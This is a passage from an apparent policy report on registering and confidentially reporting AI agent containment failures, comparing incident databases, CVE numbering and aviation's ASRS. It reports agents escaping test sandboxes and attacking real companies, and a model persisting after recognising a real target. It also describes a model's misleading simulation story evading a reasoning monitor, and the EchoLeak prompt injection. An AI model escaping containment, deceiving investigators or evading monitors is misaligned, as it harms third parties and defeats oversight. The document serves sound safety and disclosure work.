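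AIR holds only public disclosures, which leave out much of what another developer would want to know. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show whether the safeguards held. The field for the tools the agent could access is empty in every record. Developers could fill in both from their own logs, so confidential reports would add the most here.

Ownership is another obstacle to AIR becoming the common registry. A company, Enkrypt AI, owns the Agent Incident Registry website and asks people to contact it before they reuse the data, though it plans an open licence. Kumar and colleagues disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells agent-security products. They had planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not running when they froze the data. This is tolerable for a public catalogue because readers can check the sources, but a frontier developer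 would be rash to send reports of unpublished failures to a company that might sell security products to its competitors.

### The general databases

Older databases cover all kinds of AI, from chatbots to self-driving cars. Most of the counts below come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The figure for AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies, is the number of entries that *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) took from it.

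| Database | Entries in 2026 | What one entry covers | Where entries come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,460 | An alleged harm or near harm | Volunteers' submissions, which editors review |
| OECD monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | An event that led to harm, or plausibly could | News articles, which software groups and classifies |
| AIAAIC | At least 1,478 | An incident or controversy | Public sources, which people select |
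| MIT AI Incident Tracker | None of its own | An AI Incident Database record with added labels | The AI Incident Database |
| AIR | 487 | An event, campaign, advisory or flaw involving an agent | 17 kinds of public source |

None of them uses a boundary crossing as its threshold. Their totals are not comparable either, and adding them would count many events several times. The AI Incident Database files a company document and two news articles about an escape by Claude Mythos Preview under one number. The OECD monitor groups articles in a rolling four-day window, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that later coverage of an event may therefore become a new entry. Anthropic published its main accounts of the Irregular break-ins on 30 July, 31 August and 9 September, and a system that relied on dates could easily have recorded them as three events.

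News-based databases also reflect what journalists choose to cover. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures, found that OpenAI was linked to more recorded incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. It warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI's total therefore depends partly on how much press coverage the company gets.

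Better-funded reporting still leaves some records missing. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites an industry finding that 43 per cent of the commercial air accidents classified for 2018 to 2023 had no published final report.

The lack of technical detail is the bigger weakness for a developer trying to prevent a repeat incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, found that the public databases do not collect agents' activity logs, system details or information about the agents' tools. Without those, a reader can learn that an agent deleted a database but not whether the cause was an ambiguous instruction, excessive access or a tool that hid an error message.

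### What a containment record needs

The table shows what a useful record of the PyPI case might have contained and what a competitor could learn from each field. Anthropic has published all these details except the supplier's name, which the evaluator itself and other companies have made public.

| Field | Entry for the PyPI case | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Claude Mythos 5, without the safeguards added at release | Which unreleased models exist and what they can do |
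| Permissions | Prompt said there was no internet access; no list of systems in scope | How the developer designs its tests |
| Boundary crossed | Test network to open internet, then PyPI and a security company's database | Weak points in the victim's systems |
| Environment supplier | Irregular | Who the developer's suppliers are |
| How it was detected | Review of old transcripts from 23 July | What the developer's monitors miss |
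| Evidence kept | Transcript, including the model's reasoning | Material for training a competing model |
| Fix | Environments isolated; live monitor that blocks unexpected internet access | How the monitor works |
| Proof of the fix | Replays against old and new monitors, and tests of newer models | Which gaps remain |

The exact version matters because investigators may need to run the agent again. Ezell and colleagues would also record settings such as the random seed, which affects the model's choices. For example, Anthropic's internal research model stopped attacking once it recognised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript. A record based on the original run alone would have made the model look safer than it was.

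A record needs separate permissions entries for what the agent could do and what it did. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on input from 23 experts, make this distinction for both tools and autonomy. They also want a record of whose identity the agent used for each action and who had delegated the task. If an agent used a stolen password, the developer needs to investigate how the agent got it, but if the operator had given the agent the account, narrowing the account's access may be enough.

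Developers must keep the evidence long enough for somebody to notice the incident. EU law sets a minimum of six months for the logs it covers, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period can end before anyone recognises a slow compromise. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August, and would probably never have found it if it had deleted its test transcripts after six months.

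An agent's own explanation of an incident is weak evidence. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. Anthropic initially accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation, but later found that the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Investigators therefore need the commands the agent ran and the responses it received, as well as its reasoning. These logs should be stored where the agent cannot alter them, because it could otherwise change them to mislead investigators.

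Developers would be most tempted to skip the field for proof that the fix worked. In July, OpenAI's agents got out through a second flaw days after the company had responded to the first, so a statement that it had fixed the problem would have been honest but wrong. For the PyPI case, Anthropic rebuilt part of the scenario and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. Other developers can see from those results that better training had reduced the problem without removing it, so they should not rely on training alone.

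### Which fields to withhold

Another developer can usually check its own systems without the transcript or the name of an unreleased model. Details of what a monitor fails to catch are harder to share, because they help both honest developers and attackers. For example, the monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the PyPI case because Mythos 5's reasoning made the simulation story convincing. Anthropic published that finding, and other companies that rely on similar monitors should want to know it, but they don't need the exact wording that made the story convincing.

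Victims also have information to protect. In its October report, Anthropic left out the names of affected organisations, both because they asked it to and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. As a result, it gave less detail about each case. A registry could release a fuller description once the victim had fixed the weakness.

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest separating the evidence a developer keeps from the information it discloses, and using broad categories instead of free text. But even totals can help reveal who reported an incident. Suppose a registry published the number of incidents in a category only once it had five reports. A rival could file four invented ones. If a total of five then appeared, the rival would know that somebody else had reported a real incident, and with so few frontier developers it might guess who. Checking that each report is genuine would make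 this much harder. An attacker could also provoke an incident, hoping that the resulting report would reveal something confidential.

### Why careful developers look worse

Developers can report only what they notice, which is often very little. According to the technology news site CTech, Anthropic had real-time monitoring during the Irregular tests but had not set it up for this kind of event because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The company also missed the January break-in when it first searched old transcripts, because it overlooked a set of runs with internet access.

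A company that invests in better monitors will find more incidents and, if it is honest, report more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on insurance for AI agents, lists this among the known biases in companies' own disclosures. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got out of its sandbox through a service that looks up internet addresses. Parekh, citing Fortune, writes that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, though staff took two and a half hours to stop the training. OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models, and the press covered the escape widely. A developer without such monitoring could have missed the same escape and avoided both the pause and the coverage.

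Developers that search less will tend to find fewer incidents, so ranking them by their number of reports would reward a weak search. Anthropic has disclosed four break-ins in Irregular's environments and Meta has disclosed one, but nobody can tell whose agents behave better without knowing how thoroughly each company searched. Each developer should tell the registry how many runs it examined, over what period and by what method, even if it found no incidents.

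An incident rate also needs the right denominator. Mengesha and colleagues recommend defining who or what had the opportunity to cause harm before counting how often harm occurred. For containment, a sensible measure would be the share of test runs that crossed a boundary each quarter, counting only runs with a possible route to outside systems. AISI's disclosure of ten out of 122 runs comes close to this. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts does not, because it deliberately covered a very wide range of runs, many of which probably had no such route. Dividing four incidents by 481 million would give a low but almost meaningless rate.

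Comparing a developer only with its own past is safer as long as its monitoring stays the same, but in 2026 monitoring changed. OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to review old transcripts, and both companies added monitors over the following weeks. Some of the autumn's rise in reported incidents must come from that extra searching, but the public figures do not show how much.

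## Numbering containment failures in the manner of CVE

Software companies have numbered security flaws since 1999 through Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Some of the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in the summer of 2026 were in a commercial product, so OpenAI could report them through the ordinary channels. That product's CVE records show how the system works and what it leaves out when an AI agent exploits a flaw.

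### One flaw from discovery to score

The package service in OpenAI's sandbox was Artifactory, a JFrog product. In late June, agents sent one of Artifactory's older functions a forged administrator token and received a valid one in return. OpenAI discovered the takeover on 5 July and reported the flaw privately to JFrog the next day. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the party able to fix a flaw and publishes after an agreed delay, called an embargo. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) leave the length of the embargo to each participant's own policy.

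A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation allowed to assign CVE numbers within a defined scope, and it can reserve a number for a flaw during an embargo. The CNA is often the supplier, as JFrog is for its own products. JFrog released its fixes on 27 July, three weeks after OpenAI's first report, and announced them in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). The release fixed nine numbered flaws, according to noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026*. OpenAI's researchers received credit for eight, including CVE-2026-66014, and a researcher at another company received credit for the ninth.

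CVE-2026-66014 is a flaw in JFrog's Artifactory that lets an attacker with limited access gain more than intended. A CVE record must describe the flaw, name at least one affected product and link to a public source. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists the affected versions, so customers can check whether theirs is among them. It also classifies the flaw as CWE-287, a problem with authentication. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues kinds of weakness, whereas each CVE number identifies one instance. JFrog's customers need the CVE number to find the right update, while a company that makes a similar product could use the CWE category to look for the same kind of mistake in its own code.

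After a CVE record is published, other organisations add information to it, which is called enrichment. On 27 July, CISA added an assessment that noted no exploitation to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-66018* (2026), the record of another Artifactory flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, adds severity details from public information, as in NVD's *CVE-2026-66014 Detail*. Most severity scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. CERT.hr's Croatian entry, *CVE-2026-66014* (2026), gives that flaw 8.8, while CVE-2026-66018 scored 6.5. Scoring flaws separately can understate their combined danger. ToolsLib (2026) reports that JFrog warned in its release notes that an attacker who chained several of the flaws could mount a critical attack if the customer had turned on anonymous access, which is off by default.

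Another AI developer can't learn from any of this how OpenAI's agents got out. noze found no CVE publicly tied to the takeover in early July. The description of CVE-2026-66014 resembles the flaw that OpenAI reported on 6 July, but that doesn't establish that they are the same flaw. JFrog's customers don't need to know which flaws the agents used, because installing the update fixes all nine. A developer designing a sandbox would want to know which ones they used, and in what order.

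The embargo also delayed warnings to other developers. Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* on 28 July that the product had only just been confirmed as Artifactory. Any rival that used Artifactory as its sandbox's only connection to the outside had gone three weeks without a warning, and in that time OpenAI's agents had escaped through the same product again. A registry could have sent a vaguer notice on 6 July saying that agents were attacking package services from inside sandboxes. Other developers could then have watched those services more closely, and attackers would have learned little.

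### Who assigns numbers, and how they count

CNAs report to organisations called Roots, which report to top-level Roots. MITRE, an American non-profit, is the programme's secretariat, a top-level Root and a CNA of last resort, which assigns numbers when no other CNA will. A board approves the rules, and the current version took effect on 25 August 2026.

The CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign a number. If a flaw is already public and that CNA refuses, or does not answer within 72 hours, a Root must decide whether the flaw is real and, if so, direct another CNA to number it. A supplier therefore can't keep a public flaw off the list by ignoring it. Anyone who disagrees with a decision should first try to settle it with the CNA, and can then open a formal dispute. A contested record can stay online with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. A containment registry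 could have used such a tag when Irregular and its critics disagreed about whether its customers had suffered one incident or several.

The main counting rules are:

- Flaws that someone can fix independently of each other get separate numbers. If the CNA is unsure whether they are independent, it should assign one number.
- Flaws that depend on each other completely share one number.
- Products that contain the same faulty code share one number. If they don't share the code, or the CNA can't tell, each should get its own.

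A flaw gets one CVE number no matter how many attacks exploit it or how many victims they affect.

### Strains on the system

In April 2025, MITRE warned that its US government contract to run CVE would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment, and several board members announced a foundation intended to end the programme's dependence on one government. MITRE still held its central roles under the August 2026 rules. A new registry with a single funder would face the same risk, and companies might hesitate to build their procedures around it.

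The volume of reports has since become a more constant problem. *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports 48,171 CVEs for 2025 and one forecast of 70,135 for 2026. AI probably caused much of the growth. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws by itself. Epoch AI found that June had more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity CVEs as any month before April.

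Enrichment has not kept up. In April 2026, NIST announced that it would enrich only flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and flaws in software that was critical or used by the federal government, according to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*. The rest have no scheduled date for enrichment. Repairs are even slower. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in others' software. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, who had patched 629. Some of the reports may be false positives, but most of the gap is unfinished work. Assigning a number takes much less work than checking a report and fixing the fault, and a containment registry would need to pay for people who can check reports.

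Europe has responded in two ways. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, now acts as a Root within CVE and appointed the company VulNow as a CNA on 1 July, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). This spreads responsibility but keeps one set of numbers. GCVE, which started in Luxembourg, is a separate system with its own numbering authorities. It is developing a way for the community to propose corrections to CVE records under matching identifiers, so that readers can tell a proposal from the official record (GCVE, 2026). It also has a standard format for "sightings", or observations linked to a known flaw. A similar format could link a containment flaw to each incident in which an agent used it.

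### What CVE already covers

CVE works well for flaws in AI products that people can buy or install. The organizations that assign CVE numbers may not refuse one solely because the technology is AI. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot, received the number CVE-2025-32711. When a user asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve a specially written email, follow instructions hidden in it and send private data out through a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but they could still use the number to ask whether they had been exposed. The CVE rules also provide a tag for flaws in products that exist only as hosted services.

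Agent frameworks, the software people use to build agents, fit CVE even more easily. CVE-2025-3248 affected the framework Langflow and allowed anyone who could reach a Langflow server to run code on it without logging in. Version 1.3.0 fixed the flaw, so users only had to check their version and update.

Kimi K3's access to GitHub is a borderline case. AISI's testing software, Inspect, is publicly available, so a flaw in it could get a number. Under the CVE rules, a surprising or poorly documented default setting should count as a vulnerability, but a well-documented change that an authorised user makes should not. Whether this incident should get a number therefore depends on whether the setting that let the model reach GitHub was a default, and how clearly AISI had documented it.

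### What CVE leaves out

Most of the 2026 incidents began in places that outsiders cannot inspect. The CVE rules advise against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available, which includes a developer's internal test environment. This makes sense for ordinary software, since nobody else has a copy to update. But rival developers build similar environments and can make the same mistake without sharing any code, so they would still benefit from a record.

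A model's tendencies are harder to number than a faulty setting. JFrog could say which versions of Artifactory were safe, but when Anthropic replayed the PyPI case, it could only show that its newer models misbehaved less often than Mythos 5, so the flaw cannot be listed as either open or fixed. CVE also would not normally assign a number when an agent talks its way past a monitor, because the rules advise against counting the bypass of an inherently imperfect detection method as a vulnerability.

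Hosted models also change without users installing anything. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who receive a complaint about a model want its version, how the user reached it and the user's location. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Claude alone comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its developer interface and other companies' products. CVE records can identify affected products by date instead of version, which would help here only if the developer disclosed when it changed the model.

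The most serious gap is in the evidence available to outsiders. Anyone with a copy of Artifactory can test it and challenge JFrog's account, but only Irregular and its customers could see Irregular's environments, and the proof of what happened in them was in private transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain. If only the supplier or its customer has the evidence, an outsider has no basis for opening a dispute. CVE's rules also require a public source for every record and direct CNAs to reject a number if nobody publishes the flaw, so CVE cannot hold a permanently confidential report.

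### Numbering the Irregular incidents

Under the official CVE rules, the fault behind the Irregular break-ins would probably not get a number, because the environments were not publicly available. A containment registry that dropped this restriction but kept the other rules would first need to decide whether an open internet connection is a flaw. Anthropic writes that neither it nor Irregular knew about the connection until Anthropic's review in July. The connection is therefore closer to a surprising default than to a documented choice, so it should qualify as a flaw.

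The registry would then ask what someone could have fixed separately. The table lists four candidates.

| Candidate flaw | Fix | Developers known to be affected | Own number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test machines had an open internet connection | Close or filter the connection | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google | Yes |
| The made-up target's name matched a real domain | Check names before each test, or reserve the domain | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes |
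| The prompt did not list the systems in scope | Rewrite the prompt | Anthropic | No; a kind of weakness |
| The model carried on after recognising a real target | Retrain the model, with partial success | Anthropic | No; a kind of weakness |

The matching name and the open connection are better numbered separately. The name did no harm until the connection was open, which could be a reason to use one number, because CVE treats two conditions as one flaw when one occurs only because of the other. But the name can cause trouble without any misconfiguration, since Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic. In those tests, the connection has to stay open and checking the name is the main protection. The open connection was also dangerous without the matching name, as the malicious package on PyPI showed.

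The prompt and the model's behaviour fit better in a catalogue of kinds of weakness, like CWE. Other developers write their own prompts and train their own models, so they would not have Anthropic's exact flaw, but they could easily have one of the same kind. Kimi K3's environment would also belong in that catalogue, alongside Irregular's, under undeclared internet access.

It is uncertain even how many numbers the connection should get. Anthropic's first three incidents arose in three different scenarios. If all three scenarios used the same network configuration, theCNA would assign one number under the shared-code rule. If Irregular configured each scenario separately, or if the CNA can't tell, each would get its own. It isn't clear from the public accounts which happened, and only Irregular is likely to know. A registry should be able to ask Irregular, and to merge or split the numbers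 later, as CNAs can.

A single number for everything would fit Irregular's description of the incidents as one underlying issue, but it would hide the naming problem. A developer could read that Irregular had closed the connection, conclude that the danger was over, and run its own online test with a made-up company that shared a real company's name. A number for each of the nine break-ins might lead rivals to search for nine separate causes, and it would make it easier to guess which developer each number belonged to. Four numbers, one per developer, would mostly identify Irregular's customers.

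The registry could also handle late discoveries, because it would have two numbers for the flaws and a linked record for each break-in. When Anthropic found its January break-in, it would have attached a new incident record to the existing number for the connection, and the other developers would have learned that they needed to search back at least to January.

### Scoring one incident

CVSS scores a flaw by how easy it is to exploit and how much damage that can cause. The table applies version 3.1, also used for the Artifactory scores above, to Anthropic's worst incident, in which Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the company with the matching domain. The scoring treats the test environment as the faulty system and the agent as the attacker.

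| Measure | Choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local, since the agent was already on the test machine | 0.55 |
| Attack complexity | Low, since the connection was open | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | Low, since the agent needed only the access it had been given | 0.68 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Changed, since the damage was outside the test environment | Selects the formula |
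| Confidentiality | High, since the agent took credentials and reached live data | 0.56 |
| Integrity | No reported effect | 0 |
| Availability | No reported effect | 0 |

The calculation has three steps:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 2.01
- Impact = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)^15 = 3.99
- Base score = 1.08 × (2.01 + 3.99) = 6.48, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5

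A score of 6.5 is medium severity, the same score as CVE-2026-66018. It also depends on the scorer's judgement. Someone who decided that the agent had attacked over a network would get 7.7. The PyPI case, which came through the same sort of open connection, scores 8.4 if the malicious code that ran on other people's systems counts as a high loss of integrity.

The larger problem is that CVSS assumes an attacker who wants to get in, whereas much of what a developer needs to know about an agent is whether it will try. Only two of the seven models in AISI's July test went out of bounds, yet CVSS would give the open connection the same score for all of them. The score also leaves out how long the break-in went unnoticed and that Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the company was real. It would be the same if the agent had broken into ten companies. A registry could keep CVSS for ordinary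 software flaws such as those in Artifactory. For containment incidents, it would do better to publish separately the share of runs that crossed the boundary, the number of outside systems affected and the time to detection.

### Extending the system to AI

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) proposed a standard AI Flaw Report and a Disclosure Coordination Center. A report would identify the system, describe how to reproduce the flaw and name the policy it violated. For flaws in a model's output, it would also state how often the bad output appeared, which partly solves the problem of tendencies that no patch removes. The centre would send each report to everyone who might need to act, including developers, hosting services and government agencies, and set a delay before publication. The proposal is based on the observation that a flaw in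 one model is often present in others.

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, puts part of this into practice. Longpre and colleagues first surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three let people report anonymously, and the forms ranged from seven fields to 53. The researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Reporters first indicate whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously, and then see only the relevant questions. They can send the finished report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once.

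FLARE-AI became public on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Even with full delivery, it would have been of limited use in the Irregular case. It chooses recipients largely by the model or product that the reporter names, but the fault here was in a supplier's environment, and the people who needed to know were the supplier's other customers. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through the AI supply chain to future work. FLARE-AI also does not store reports centrally. This protects the people who file them, but it means that the tool cannot recognise two reports of the same flaw and give them one number.

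The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has become a CNA, at first only for flaws in its own software tools, and its AI foundation is working with other CNAs on how to coordinate the handling of flaws specific to agents. CISA also wants AI companies to take a larger part in CVE. A CNA for agents could number flaws in agent frameworks and hosted agents right away, but for internal test environments it would need an exception from the CVE board or a change in the rules. The rules leave some room for this, because CNAs that cannot reach a clear decision are supposed to err on the side of assigning a number, and the programme must consider changes if people come to agree on a new sort of "vulnerability-like" issue. But an exception for private environments would not remove the requirement to publish.

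Confidential incident reports therefore need their own series of numbers. In its count of software flaws, Anthropic posts a hash for findings it has not yet published. The hash is a short code computed from the text, so anyone can later use it to check that the published details match the original. A registry could likewise issue a number and a hash on the day a developer files a confidential report. If the developer later changed its explanation, as Anthropic did between July and September, investigators could compare the two accounts and confirm that nobody had rewritten the earlier one.

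## Confidential reporting on the aviation model

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a Virginia mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* explains that there was no way to share the warning with other airlines. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976.

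### Why the regulator does not receive the reports

The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), first tried to collect reports itself. In spring 1975 it set up a programme and offered to waive discipline for people who reported promptly, except in cases such as accidents, crimes and gross negligence. According to General Aviation News (2012), it received no reports. Reynard, who directed ASRS, describes the failure more mildly in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, writing that people had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that "you cannot be the recipient of the information", according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

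The FAA then asked NASA to take over, because NASA did aviation research and had no power to discipline anyone. The FAA still pays for most of the scheme. ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings, one of its founders. The FAA had already offered a waiver in 1975, so having NASA receive the reports instead probably made much of the difference. But the FAA's deputy administrator also insisted on strong immunity for the new scheme, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

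A government body could therefore run an AI registry, provided it had no power to punish the people reporting to it. Staffing would be harder. ASRS employs active and retired pilots, along with retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA bars its analysts from also working for the FAA or airlines. Few people have retired from frontier AI development, and a registry that hired engineers still working for one developer would show them other developers' failures.

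### From report to alert

Pilots file most ASRS reports, but controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else involved in aviation can file one too. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process, which has changed little in decades:

1. The reporter fills in a form online or on paper. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still attached.
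3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
4. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved. It returns the strip, stamped with the date, as proof of filing, and keeps no copy.
5. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can fix it. Urgent alerts go out as soon as the identifying details are gone.
6. Analysts combine reports of the same event, code the most useful ones and add them to a public database. NASA then destroys the originals.

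In one 2023 case, two official charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon. NASA, which could not order a correction itself, sent an alert, and an FAA office replied that it expected to have the charts corrected by October.

Two of these steps would cause problems for an AI registry. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify reports. That is tolerable in aviation, where airport staff can inspect a taxiway sign reported as confusing and a pilot gains little by inventing one. Rivals might try to probe an AI registry with invented reports, so it would need to check each report before deleting the reporter's name.

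Destroying the originals also makes later corrections harder. Anthropic substantially changed its explanation of the Irregular break-ins after July, and by then an ASRS-style registry would no longer have been able to tell which record was Anthropic's. If the developer held the only copy of a receipt like the stamped strip, it could use it to correct the record later, and the registry would have no list of names for a court to demand.

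### What the immunity covers

Limited immunity is a promise that a timely report will spare the reporter some penalties, with stated exceptions. Reynard distinguishes two kinds. Under use immunity, the FAA cannot use the report, or anything derived from it, as evidence against the reporter. Transactional immunity protects the reporter from a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way.

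ASRS offers both. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will not seek reports from NASA or use them for enforcement, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, it may still record a finding against the person, but it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend their certificate if they meet four conditions. The table shows how each condition would suit an AI developer.

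| FAA condition | How it would apply to an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it | Anthropic published within six days of finding its break-ins. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet weeks before the Hugging Face attack, so its deadline would be open to dispute. |
| The violation was inadvertent, not deliberate | The test would have to concern the staff's intentions, since Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real target. |
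| It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show a lack of competence | Break-ins might well be excluded. Open connections and blocked attempts would usually qualify. |
| The FAA had found no violation by the person in the previous five years | A company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests could lose its protection for years after a single finding. |

The exclusion of crimes and accidents matters most. ASRS sends accident reports elsewhere, although the Linux Foundation, which cites it as a model for the SAFE exchange, describes it as designed to "analyze and respond to flight accidents". An AI scheme with the same exclusions would probably not cover the attack on Hugging Face or the PyPI case. It would still cover AISI's test, Kimi K3's visit to GitHub and any open connection that no agent had yet used. Those are the incidents that developers are least likely to publish on their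 own, so a confidential scheme would still be useful.

The FAA's waiver was originally broader, but the agency narrowed it in 1979 after a controversy. Reynard thinks that keeping the original terms would eventually have ended both the waiver and the programme. Reporting kept growing under the narrower terms. He also considers use immunity essential, but thinks a scheme might succeed without transactional immunity. This is encouraging for AI, because developers hold no certificate for an agency to suspend. They have more reason to fear that a frank report will be used as evidence in a lawsuit. The FAA's waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties, so the safe harbours proposed for AI developers would have to address the use of reports in lawsuits separately.

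### What the reports can show

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in its early days. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at over 2.3 million, from which the agency has issued more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026, a quieter month, ASRS received 8,846 reports and sent 36 alerts, or about one for every 246 reports.

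There is good evidence that the scheme gets hazards fixed. In the first quarter, ASRS sent 130 alerts and received responses to 108, and action was under way on 70 of those. NASA credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which keeps crews from doing non-essential tasks during critical parts of a flight. But NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Aircraft, training and ground equipment all improved over the same 50 years, so better accident statistics can't show how many accidents ASRS prevented.

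The reports cannot give accident or incident rates either. People choose whether to file, and someone who fears a penalty has an extra reason to file. A rise in reports may reflect more danger, more trust in the scheme or an easier form. Analysts also select which reports enter the public database. As Kumar and colleagues note, NASA itself warns that its reports cannot establish how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common.

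Confidential reports can capture far fewer events than occur. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers a collision near Washington's Reagan airport in January 2025. The NTSB searched the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) database for earlier close calls there between aeroplanes and helicopters and found 33 between 1988 and 2024, or less than one a year. Radar data showed that a commercial aeroplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. Many of these encounters were probably routine, since pilots there often kept clear of each other by sight. But in 85 of them, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

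### Sharing between airlines

ASRS collects accounts from individuals. Two other American programmes involve the airlines directly and come closer to what competing AI developers would need.

Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), staff report safety problems to their own airline. A committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews each report, and the FAA limits penalties for honest mistakes. A company that runs its own scheme can collect more detail about its problems and fix them faster. But the 25th-anniversary account of ASRS warns that an airline may be tempted to suppress information that would hurt it competitively, and that other airlines learn nothing unless it shares the reports. Most of the airline programmes supported sharing their reports with ASRS.

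The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) pools data across companies. Airlines contribute staff reports and recordings from their aircraft. MITRE, the non-profit that also helps run CVE, removes identifying details, combines the data and gives each participant a dashboard. Membership grew from 42 organisations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. PSA Airlines, whose aircraft was in the Washington collision, compared its figures with those of other carriers every month.

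Much of the ASIAS data comes from instruments, so it doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report. AI developers could similarly send a neutral body automatic counts of how often their agents tried to cross a test boundary. Another programme matches a pilot's report with the controller's report of the same event while protecting both people. Matching reports this way would suit AI tests, where the developer and the evaluator each hold part of the evidence.

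ASIAS is too slow for warnings, though. PSA told investigators that data took three to six months to appear on its dashboards. At that speed, a record filed in April would have reached other developers in July at the earliest, after Google's break-ins in May. ASIAS also does not evaluate individual events, so it would be better at finding trends than at explaining one unusual escape.

A single company is also harder to identify in an average of 45 airlines than in an average of four developers. Suppose that in mid-September 2026, before Google confirmed its break-ins, a registry had published only the total for Irregular's environments, which was nine. Anthropic had disclosed four, and OpenAI and Meta one each, so anyone could have worked out that the other three belonged to somebody else, and there were very few candidates.

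### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet that PSA was flying for American Airlines collided about half a mile from Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The helicopter was on a published route that crossed the approach to runway 33. A helicopter over the east bank of the river at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have had only about 75 feet of vertical separation from a landing aeroplane.

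Several reporting systems contained signs of the danger. Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 85 ASAP reports of close calls with helicopters near Reagan National Airport, about one in 190 of the 16,116 ASAP reports about the airport. Controllers had also filed reports, under both mandatory and voluntary schemes. Some of the reports mentioned runway 33, and others described helicopters flying too high.

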